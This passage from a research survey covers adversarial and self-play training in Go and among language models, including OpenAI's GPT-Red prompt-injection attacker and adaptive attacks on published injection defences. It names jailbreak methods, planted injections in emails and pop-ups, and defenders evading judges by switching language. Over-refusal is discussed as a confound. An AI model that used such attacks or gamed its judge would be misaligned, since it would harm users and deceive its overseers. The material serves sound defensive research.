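The results from the middle rounds would have been misleading on their own. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat when those defenders used 16 or more visits. But the ninth attacker beat every earlier defender, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the weaker attackers got stuck at local optima.

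### Close to a best response and still exploitable

In the final round, the defender used 300 visits and won about 97% of its training games against the eighth attacker, so its best-response gap against that attacker was at most about 0.03. The second separate attacker won 91% of games against the defender at 512 visits, even though the extra visits should make the defender stronger. The defender's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.5.

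More training against the eighth attacker could not have removed this weakness, because the defender had almost nothing left to gain from it. The gap between the defender and a best response reopened with the ninth attacker. Tseng and colleagues report that even an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring. A best response would therefore win nearly every game against the ninth attacker, but the defender won only 41% at 4,096 visits. They did not train a tenth defender, so nobody knows how quickly the same network would have learned to do better.

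The attacker's 42% win rate against the defender at 65,536 visits is good evidence of a specific weakness, because the attacker relies on a trick that a human amateur would see through and searches less than a hundredth as much as the defender. However, it does not establish any exploitability under the formula, because a copy of the defender with the same search would win 50%.

Hardening also made the defender slightly weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network with 4,096 visits each, though it remained far stronger than any human. The extra losses may come from the training method rather than a real conflict between strength and robustness.

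### Attack costs and defence costs

The attackers look cheap or expensive depending on which training costs enter the comparison. All figures are in GPU-days:

| Comparison | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's cost divided by defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker and final defender, all training | 7,337 | 28,296 | 0.26 |
| First separate attacker and final defender, all training | 1,401 | 28,296 | 0.05 |
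| All nine attack rounds and all nine defence rounds | 5,114 | 282 | 18 |
| Ninth attack round and ninth defence round | 1,005 | 85 | 12 |

The defender's total of 28,296 includes 21,681 for the original KataGo network and about 6,300 for the attackers it practised against. The first two rows therefore compare the compute used for an attack with all the compute used to build a hardened program, which is relevant to someone attacking a finished one. The last two rows compare the compute used to find attacks with the compute used to learn to stop them. A defender can learn to stop a known attack with little compute, but its developer must first use compute to find the attack.

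*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, concludes that attacks on the hardened programs needed more training compute than attacks on undefended KataGo. The figures support this at high visit counts. The original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training, while the two separate attackers levelled off at 4% and 5% after totals of 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days. The ninth attacker did much better but needed 7,337 GPU-days.

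The hardened program was no harder to beat at low visit counts. The first separately trained attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit undefended KataGo. Hardening therefore gave the most protection when the defender searched a lot.

The separate attackers might also have improved with more training. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against heavy search. Tseng and colleagues say they cannot tell from the training curves whether their attackers had reached a limit or were about to make a similar jump.

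### Changing the network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. If so, an architecture that connects distant parts of the board more directly would give the defender a better policy class.

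Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program only on its own games, using a vision transformer, a network that can compare any two regions of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, the program played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professional players. A new cyclic attacker beat it 78% of the time at that setting. The original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

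The transformer program trained for 563 GPU-days. Adapting the attacker took 409 GPU-days, and the attacker's full training history took 2,632, more than four times the defender's. The experiment is good evidence that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks, but it does not show that attackers can exploit a fully trained transformer program with little compute.

With longer training, the transformer became stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original attacker. The same happened to a convolutional network trained in a similar way for comparison. At equal playing strength, the transformer may have been slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional network.

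A network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers did better against the original attacker than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained both networks on the same human games, then started 720 games from positions in which a ring was already present. The attacker won 23.9% of games against the mixed network and 70.4% against the convolutional one, so architecture affected how well the networks handled this attack. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo's hardened versions had also done well against the original attacker before losing to new ones.

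In a discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the researchers report that having a convolutional network process larger neighbourhoods brought no improvement. They consider the test inconclusive because the network was trained on old KataGo games instead of its own.

### Why the defences failed

The attackers in the nine-round experiment varied little. All of them descended from the original cyclic attacker and used rings, although the size, position and contents of the rings changed. Finding attacks took 95% of the compute spent on the nine rounds, which limited how many the defender could train against. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or using methods such as policy-space response oracles that train against a population of strategies.

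The defender saw many examples of the cyclic attack but failed to learn the general idea, and lack of variety does not explain this failure. The attacks are much the same to a human player, who can stop nearly all of them by knowing how to stop one. The defender seems to have learned separate answers to particular shapes. KataGo's official training had the same problem, although it used different examples. The ninth attacker had never trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

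The defence rounds were also short, at 1.3% of the compute used to train the original KataGo network. But training for longer against the same attackers would probably not have helped. In the first round, the defender's win rate levelled off after 14 of the 61 GPU-days, and in the ninth it stayed near 97% throughout. To improve the defence, more training would have to include new attacks. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that enough adversarial training could make KataGo take too much compute to exploit, but nobody has tested this with a much larger and more varied set of attackers.

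The programs that failed also have self-play in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that mostly plays copies of itself may rarely explore positions in which it misjudges groups. Both players would make the same mistake about a ring, so neither would learn to exploit it. This explanation fits the transformer result, but they did not compare self-play with another training method, so the evidence is indirect.

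The newest KataGo network attacked in these experiments dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. No test of these networks against a newly trained attacker has been found from 2025 or 2026, and testing them against the old attackers would reveal little about how they would fare against new ones. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defences for other reinforcement-learning agents against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. The settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from one defence to another, so a fair test of a new defence needs attackers tuned to it.

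## How close do research games between language models come?

Most research games between language models report attack success rates, which don't show how far the players are from equilibrium. The exception is the Red Teaming Game, whose exploitability Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated throughout training in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. Later systems include Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC, anchored bipolicy self-play and AdvGRPO. AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trains the attacker first so that the defender doesn't dominate.

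### How the six systems train

In the Red Teaming Game, attacker and defender talk for three rounds. The first prompt comes from a human-written set, and the attacker writes the next two after reading the defender's answers. A toxicity model scores each answer, above zero if harmful and below zero if safe. The attacker's reward is that score plus a bonus for varied prompts, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's. Each side keeps a growing list of models and plays a mixture of them, as in policy-space response oracles. New models train against the opponent's mixture with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an output more likely if its reward was higher than a second network predicted and limits the size of each change.

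Liu and colleagues train Self-RedTeam with a simpler rule, Re++, which drops the second network and compares each reward with an average. They found it critical to calculate that average separately for attacker and defender, because one network receives opposite rewards in its two roles. Each player reasons privately before writing, and its opponent sees only the final text. Anchored bipolicy self-play, by La Malfa and colleagues, keeps the same rewards and update rule but gives each role its own adapter.

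AdvGame, the system in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trains two full networks on comparisons instead of scores. A judge reads two answers to the same attack and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the defender, $\pi_0$ is its reference model, and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the defender to that reference. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of prompts. The attacker's reward favours prompts that make the defender comply with a harmful request or deflect a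 benign one. If that reward were the reverse of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish.

MAGIC and AdvGRPO use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples $G$ outputs for the same input and gives output $i$, which earns reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If every output sampled for an input earns the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that input. If a defender answers a harmful request unsafely 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, only about 4% of groups of four sampled answers contain an unsafe one, so training slows down well before the failures disappear. A weak attacker likewise learns nothing from a group in which all its attacks fail.

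Wen and colleagues first train MAGIC's attacker on worked examples of 20 kinds of rewriting. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train their attacker against GPT-4.1 by reinforcement learning, then update the attacker and defender in turn, ten steps at a time. They found that the defender dominates if both start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

| System | Players | Size in billions of parameters | Training judge | Update rule |
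|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Teaming Game | Lists of attackers and defenders | 3 | Toxicity model | PPO |
| Self-RedTeam | One network in both roles | 3 to 14 | WildGuard | Re++ |
| AdvGame | Two networks | 7 and 8 | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) or Llama 3.3 (70 billion), comparing pairs | DPO and variants |
| MAGIC | Two networks | 7 to 14 | Qwen3Guard | GRPO |
| Anchored bipolicy self-play | Two adapters on one frozen network | 3 to 14 | WildGuard | Re++ |
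| AdvGRPO | Two networks with adapters | Defender 7, attacker 7 or 14 | GPT-4.1 | GRPO |

### The one reported exploitability figure

Exploitability in the Red Teaming Game fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. Ma and colleagues define exploitability as NashConv, measured in points on the toxicity model's scale. For comparison, average toxicity in matches between differently trained models ranged from −9.65 to 10.02.

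Ma and colleagues conclude that the players reached an approximate equilibrium. However, their best responses are trained networks, so 0.8 is only a lower bound. Each new attacker in the Red Teaming Game starts from the same fine-tuned model, so it is less likely to inherit its predecessor's blind spots than the attackers in the nine-round Go experiment, which were each developed from the previous one.

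Both sides improved. The last attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the untrained attacker. When the last attacker faced the last defender, about 10% of attacks in the later rounds succeeded.

Ma and colleagues also trained a defender without the game, against one frozen attacker, until its performance levelled off. Average toxicity against that attacker was −9.65, a clear win for the defender, but it rose to 7.43 when the same defender met an attacker from the game. The defender was still highly exploitable, even though it had learned a good response to the attacker it trained against.

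### Attacks from outside the game

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on 14 benchmarks and report that it cuts attack success by up to 95%. The success rate of plain harmful requests against Llama 3.1 fell by that much, from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised, it fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the average improvement on tests of harmful requests grew with model size, from 33% at 3 billion parameters to 45% at 14 billion.

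WildJailbreak's prompts are fixed and can't adapt to a particular defender, so attacks that search for a prompt against the finished model are a harder test. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after training. PAIR and TAP use a second model to revise failed prompts, and GCG searches with the target's gradients. AutoDAN automates the search over prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo is a later version. X-Teaming plans conversations of several turns.

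| Attack | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP | – | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| GCG | – | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |
| AutoDAN | 55.5 → 33.6 | – | 47.8 → 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | – | – | 75.0 → 54.7 |
| X-Teaming | 88 → 80 | – | 94.9 → 85.4 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the research groups used different judges and settings. But within each column, training lowered every rate, including for kinds of attack that the training attacker did not use. This is reasonable evidence that the defenders became harder to beat and did not merely memorise their opponents' prompts.

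The remaining failures also put a lower limit on exploitability. In the MAGIC test, X-Teaming counts as successful if any of ten strategies works, but 43.0% of its individual attempts also succeeded. A defender that refused all these requests would have had a rate of zero. MAGIC's defender therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.43 in a game that scores only harm and allows several turns. The original model's figure was 0.507, so training achieved little on this measure. MAGIC's own training used single prompts, so X-Teaming could also attack over several turns, which the training attacker could not.

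### Learning opponents and fixed ones

Three of the research groups compared a learning attacker with a fixed one. Self-RedTeam's fixed attacker was a data set, AdvGame's was a model that had learned only the required format, and MAGIC's was the frozen pre-trained attacker. The last two columns give results on WildJailbreak's harmful and benign prompts.

| System and defender size | Attacker in training | Attack success | Benign requests answered |
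|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 14 billion | Fixed | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam, 14 billion | Learning | 37.2% | 96.9% |
| AdvGame, 7 billion | Fixed | 16.6% | – |
| AdvGame, 7 billion | Learning | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| MAGIC, 7 billion | Fixed | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| MAGIC, 7 billion | Learning | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Training with a learning attacker made the defender safer in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC it made the defender less safe on these prompts but also less likely to refuse benign ones. On XSTest, which contains harmless questions that look dangerous, MAGIC's defender answered 94.5% of those questions after training with the learning attacker and 81.2% after training with the frozen one. The learning attacker made MAGIC's defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which attack success rates alone would not have shown.

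Liu and colleagues also observed the difference between fitting an opponent and resisting new ones. Their defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks. It had little left to gain against them, so its best-response gap was probably very small. Its score for correct refusals was also higher than the self-play defender's, but it did worse on most of the tests it had not trained for.

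Other choices in AdvGame mattered more than whether the attacker learned. Scoring each answer separately instead of comparing answers raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 30.8%. The full system also generates its training text with a moving average of recent weights, and using the latest weights instead raised the rate to 49.5%. Each player then faced an opponent that changed more abruptly, which may have made training less stable.

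When the defender is fixed, the attacker tends to repeat itself. In a test by Liu and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker trained against the fixed defender also cheated more, keeping the intent of the original request in only about 60% of its rewrites.

An attacker can still settle on a narrow set of framings while the defender is learning, as happened in AdvGRPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods for keeping the attacker's word choices more random, but neither restored a range of strategies. They suggest that this narrowness may explain why their defenders still failed on about a quarter of the prompts in DAN, a collection of role-playing attacks.

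### One network or two

The clearest comparison of shared and separate weights comes from matches between systems. La Malfa and colleagues tested each system's attacker against the other's defender on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer gave substantial harmful help. They also tested both attackers against the original Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | Attacker | Success against the other system's defender | Success against the original model |
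|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Separate adapters | 17% | 35% |
| 3 billion | Shared network | 6% | 18% |
| 7 billion | Separate adapters | 18% | 24% |
| 7 billion | Shared network | 6% | 9% |

Attackers with their own adapters succeeded 11 or 12 percentage points more often in the matches between systems. With 100 requests, the margin of error on such a difference is about 9 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

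La Malfa and colleagues also conclude that the shared network makes a much weaker defender, but these matches don't establish that. The adapter attackers faced the shared defenders, so a high success rate could reflect a strong attacker or a weak defender. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter attacker was 2.7 times as successful as the shared attacker against the original model, which both faced. This difference between the attackers accounts for most of the threefold difference in the match. Playing each attacker against its own system's defender as well would separate the two effects.

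AdvGame allows a rougher comparison. The version closest to Self-RedTeam uses GRPO with ordinary scores, and differs mainly in having separate networks and rewards that don't sum to zero. In tests of 7-billion-parameter defenders by AdvGame's developers, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 22.3% against this version. On HarmBench the rates were close, at 16.8% and 14.9%. Switching AdvGame to DPO, with paired comparisons and averaged weights, lowered its rates to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and 4.7% on HarmBench. Separating the players may have helped, but the rest of the training method made at least as much difference on HarmBench.

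GRPO's poor result does not seem inherent to the method. GRPO was unstable in AdvGame, but in AdvGRPO it trained without collapsing in every variant and with every random seed. Among other changes, Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each kind of reward separately before adding them, so that a reward with little variation still affects the update.

### Longer training and stronger attackers

None of these comparisons involves training otherwise identical players for different lengths of time and then attacking each with a new exploiter, so the best evidence on training length is indirect. In AdvGRPO, the players' rewards fluctuated for about 500 steps before settling. Yet in a separate experiment limited to 300 steps, attack success rates against the defenders averaged 4.9% on HarmBench and 21.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7% and 21.2% for the best defender in the main experiment.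 The extra steps seem to have made little difference on these tests, although Bullwinkel and colleagues did not design the two experiments to compare training lengths.

Rewards can also settle because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. Wen and colleagues paired MAGIC's attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved at first, the defender caught up, and the results then stabilised, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. But AutoDAN-Turbo, which was not among these attackers, still succeeded on more than half of its requests.

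A stronger starting attacker seems to help more than extra steps. In the 300-step experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three defenders with each version of the method. Without the initial attacker training, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% instead of 21.8%. With a standard deviation of 16.9 points between random seeds, chance could explain the difference. On HarmBench the rise was smaller, from 4.9% to 7.1%, but more consistent.

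Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one also lowered the trained defender's failure rate, from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. The defender was the same size in both cases, so the improvement came from the better attacker.

### The missing tests

The main results for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC, anchored bipolicy self-play and AdvGRPO include neither a new attacker trained against the frozen final defender nor a new defender trained against the final attacker. The exploitability and best-response gaps of these five systems are therefore unmeasured, although other tests imply some limits on them. The Red Teaming Game comes closer by training new best responses for both sides in every iteration, but the search for those responses is no stronger than the game's own training.

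AdvGame's results put an upper limit on one part of the gap. Given ten attempts per request, its final attacker succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests against the final Qwen defender. Retraining the defender against that attacker could therefore lower the rate by at most 11.3 percentage points. The attack methods PAIR and TAP succeeded slightly less often, at 7.2% and 10.0%, so neither revealed a much larger weakness. GCG reached 25.3%, but it produces unreadable text, which the game deliberately excludes.

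The missing exploiter test could use existing methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1, which raised the attacker's single-prompt success rate from 23% to 79% on requests that were not in its training data. Running the same procedure against their finished defender would estimate its exploitability. Removing an attacker's safety training would not replace this attack training, since uncensored models without it succeeded on only about 11% to 55% of requests.

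Computing requirements are not an obvious obstacle either. AdvGame's runs lasted at most 48 hours on 16 processors, or 768 GPU-hours. La Malfa and colleagues trained their largest players in five hours on three processors. Training only a new attacker, for as many updates, should take no more computing than the original run. But if the attacker failed after a run of that length, that would be weak evidence of safety, since the original Go attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days.

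### When the judge is wrong

Two judges disagree about how safe MAGIC's defender is, so judge errors may account for some of its apparent improvement. Wen and colleagues scored plain HarmBench requests with Qwen3Guard, which also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, and with GPT-4o. The table gives attack success rates for versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Defender | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
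|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard count nearly the same number of successful attacks on the original model, but after MAGIC's training GPT-4o counts seven times as many as Qwen3Guard. Overfitting to Qwen3Guard cannot fully explain this gap, because Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard and shows a similar one. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard may miss the same kinds of harm, or GPT-4o may flag safe answers as harmful because they discuss a harmful subject. The two sets of tests also ran on different software, so other settings may have contributed.

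Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen3Guard improved 8 of 11 safety scores compared with training on WildGuard, although WildGuard did the testing. The search attacks used other judges, and four of the benchmarks have predefined labels. These checks make it unlikely that the defender only learned WildGuard's mistakes, but they leave the size of the improvement uncertain. Four groups tested the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam defender on WildJailbreak and got very different results:

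| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 37.5 |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | 69.6% | 41.1% | 28.5 |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 25.9 |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 17.1 |

All four found an improvement, but the largest was more than twice the smallest, so rankings that combine figures from different groups are unreliable. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues took their figures for AdvGame from its developers, who measured an attack success rate of 69.6% for the original model on WildJailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 85.9% for the same model in their own tests.

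AdvGame addresses judge errors by using paired comparisons, on the grounds that judges choose between two answers more reliably than they assign scores. With separate scores, the defender's reward during training looked better, but attacks on it succeeded 14.1% of the time on HarmBench, an outside test, compared with 4.7% with paired comparisons. The reward curves weren't comparable because they came from different judges.

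MAGIC and AdvGRPO include rules meant to close particular loopholes. MAGIC counts answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful. AdvGRPO cancels the defender's reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are from a non-Latin alphabet, because the defender might otherwise evade the judge by changing language. Ma and colleagues use the same toxicity model for training and testing, so their exploitability figure excludes any harm that this model misses.

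### When the defender refuses too much

A model can also lower attack success by refusing more often, without getting better at recognising attacks. In an extreme example from Liu and colleagues, a defence called LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1, but the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

All the systems except the Red Teaming Game reward the defender for answering benign requests, but this did not always prevent over-refusal. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, down from 98.8%, although it answered more of XSTest's questions than before. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender answered 93.6% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts with private reasoning and 52.8% without it.

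Random refusals could explain only part of the safety gain of AdvGame's Llama defender. If the defender had started refusing prompts at random until it answered 69.9% of the benign ones, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak would have fallen from 58.6% to about 41%. The actual rate was 6.4%, so the defender must have learned to treat harmful prompts differently. But WildJailbreak's benign prompts imitate the style of attacks, and a defender could also lower its attack success rate by refusing anything in that style.

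The same concern applies to the benefit of a stronger attacker in AdvGRPO. The defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker failed less often on harmful prompts than the one trained against the smaller attacker, but it also refused more of the benign WildJailbreak prompts (11.2% compared with 4.4%). Some of its extra safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse more.

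Measurement differences also affect these comparisons. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, while AdvGame's answered only 81.2%. But the original model scored 95.6% in Bullwinkel's tests and 82.4% in tests by AdvGame's developers, so neither method reduced compliance by much. La Malfa and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter defender scored 88.4% in one table and 91.5% in another. The shared network scored 88.8%, so the defender appears to refuse more often than the shared network by the first figure and less often by the second.

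The reward in the Red Teaming Game has no term for helpfulness. Ma and colleagues tested the defenders on ordinary instructions after training and found that they had become less helpful, though the drop was smaller when training conversations lasted three to five rounds instead of one or two.

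## What did self-play at production scale change?

OpenAI trained a language model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, using about as much computation as it had spent on reinforcement learning for recent production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the largest published safety training run of its kind. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. OpenAI reported large gains in robustness, but outside researchers have since trained new attackers that often beat two versions of GPT-5.6.

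Most of these attacks are prompt injections. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent may read for a user, for example to send private data to a stranger. In a direct one, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The research games between language models mostly concerned harmful requests instead. GPT-Red also practised on those, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on them.

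### The training loop

In self-play, GPT-Red and several defenders learn at the same time. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose a task, such as researching a question on the web, and one of the defenders to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attacker may write, such as a single search result, and what it must make the defender do.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender and read the responses, then submit one attack.
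4. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach, give it a reward of 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward the attacker if the attack succeeds, and the defender if it resists and completes the task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker cannot see the defender's weights, but it can learn from the defender's responses within a round. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack over many queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

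The defender must also finish the user's task, so refusing everything is a poor response. This also means the game is not exactly zero-sum, since a defender can resist the attack and still lose its reward by failing the task.

### What the controlled experiments found

Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller runs, with direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. They compared three attackers: a frozen model told to attack, a frozen model that could also query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the learning attacker became resistant to held-out attacks fastest and ended up the most resistant.

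This agrees with the results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. But self-play also made the attacker stronger, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a changing opponent from the benefit of a better one. Training a new defender against a frozen copy of the final attacker would help separate the two.

Later attackers also beat nearly all defender checkpoints more often than earlier attackers did. This is good evidence of progress, because in a cycle like that of the two-filter game, later attackers would become unable to beat some old defenders. But the evidence covers only opponents from the same run. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker without updating the defender, it did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to keep using one kind of attack.

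An attacker could become repetitive under self-play too. In preliminary runs with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged it to find each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always work against the other eight.

Tseng and colleagues had suggested the reverse for Go, with varied attackers to train one defender.

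### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

For the main run, Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The scenarios covered web browsing, email, software development and other agent tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in a replica of a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

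OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 in a separate stage. It says it used GPT-Red, which had finished its own training, to generate prompt injections for this stage. GPT-5.6 therefore learned to respond to a finished attacker, which is only the defender's half of a round in the game. The controlled experiments don't show how well this works compared with full self-play, because their frozen attackers had no training like GPT-Red's.

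Attack and defence alternate across product generations. OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train previous models. This started with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

### GPT-5.6's results

OpenAI's main tests of GPT-5.6 used attacks from different sources:

| Test | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red writes new indirect injections and can query GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeed |
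| Held-out attacks and domains | Strong attacks and types of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 resists between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human attacks | Existing attacks from the 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| Direct injections | Attacks from GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |

The scenarios in the first test were new to GPT-5.6, but it had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker. GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeed, so GPT-5.6's best-response gap in this exercise is below 0.04 if only successful attacks count.

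As in the nine-round Go experiment, a small gap does not imply low exploitability. GPT-Red is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts because it can adjust each attack to GPT-5.6's responses. But measuring exploitability would also require training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6.

The 4% figure is also not directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios instead of attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the rate as about 3.8% and points out that many attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 18 attempts. If the model's failures cluster in a few scenarios, most other scenarios may be much safer than this suggests. The exercise also left out protections that OpenAI adds around the model, so its products may be harder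 to attack than the model alone.

GPT-5.6's defence carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence that it did not merely memorise its training examples. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one data set from each domain and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 became more robust on all these tests as training progressed.

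The scores of 50% to 89% don't estimate how often an ordinary attack would fail, because some of these tests use attacks chosen for their strength. Grading errors and ambiguous cases also make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The attacks ranked by strength came from GPT-Red, so they cannot reveal weaknesses that GPT-Red never finds.

The human attacks avoid that problem, but people wrote them for earlier models and did not revise them for GPT-5.6. The attacks are also now too weak to distinguish the best models from one another. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from the same competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

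OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 had become less capable or refused more legitimate requests, and reports that its normal capabilities were unaffected. Excessive refusal is therefore an unlikely explanation for its robustness, although OpenAI designed the refusal tests itself.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Good results against existing attacks have often been misleading, as the 12 published defences mentioned earlier illustrate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose and tuned an attack for each. The table shows some of the results, with dashes where there is no directly comparable figure:

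| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Added instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | – | 100% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden second check | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

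People were still the strongest attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The detector Data Sentinel was trained as a game, with a minimax objective meant to prepare it for an attacker that adapts, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried. A minimax objective does not help much if the attacker used in training is too weak.

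Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones. Drawing on experience with image classifiers, they argue that training works only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covers. GPT-Red's self-play meets this condition for the defenders that learn alongside it. GPT-5.6's training meets it less fully, because the attacker had already finished learning.

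*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) found similar problems in defences for web agents, which click and type on websites for a user. The researchers planted misleading pop-ups on copies of ten websites. An attacker could revise each pop-up in response to the defence, with a limit of ten tries. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time against agents that see only a screenshot and 91.99% against agents that can also read a list of the page's elements.

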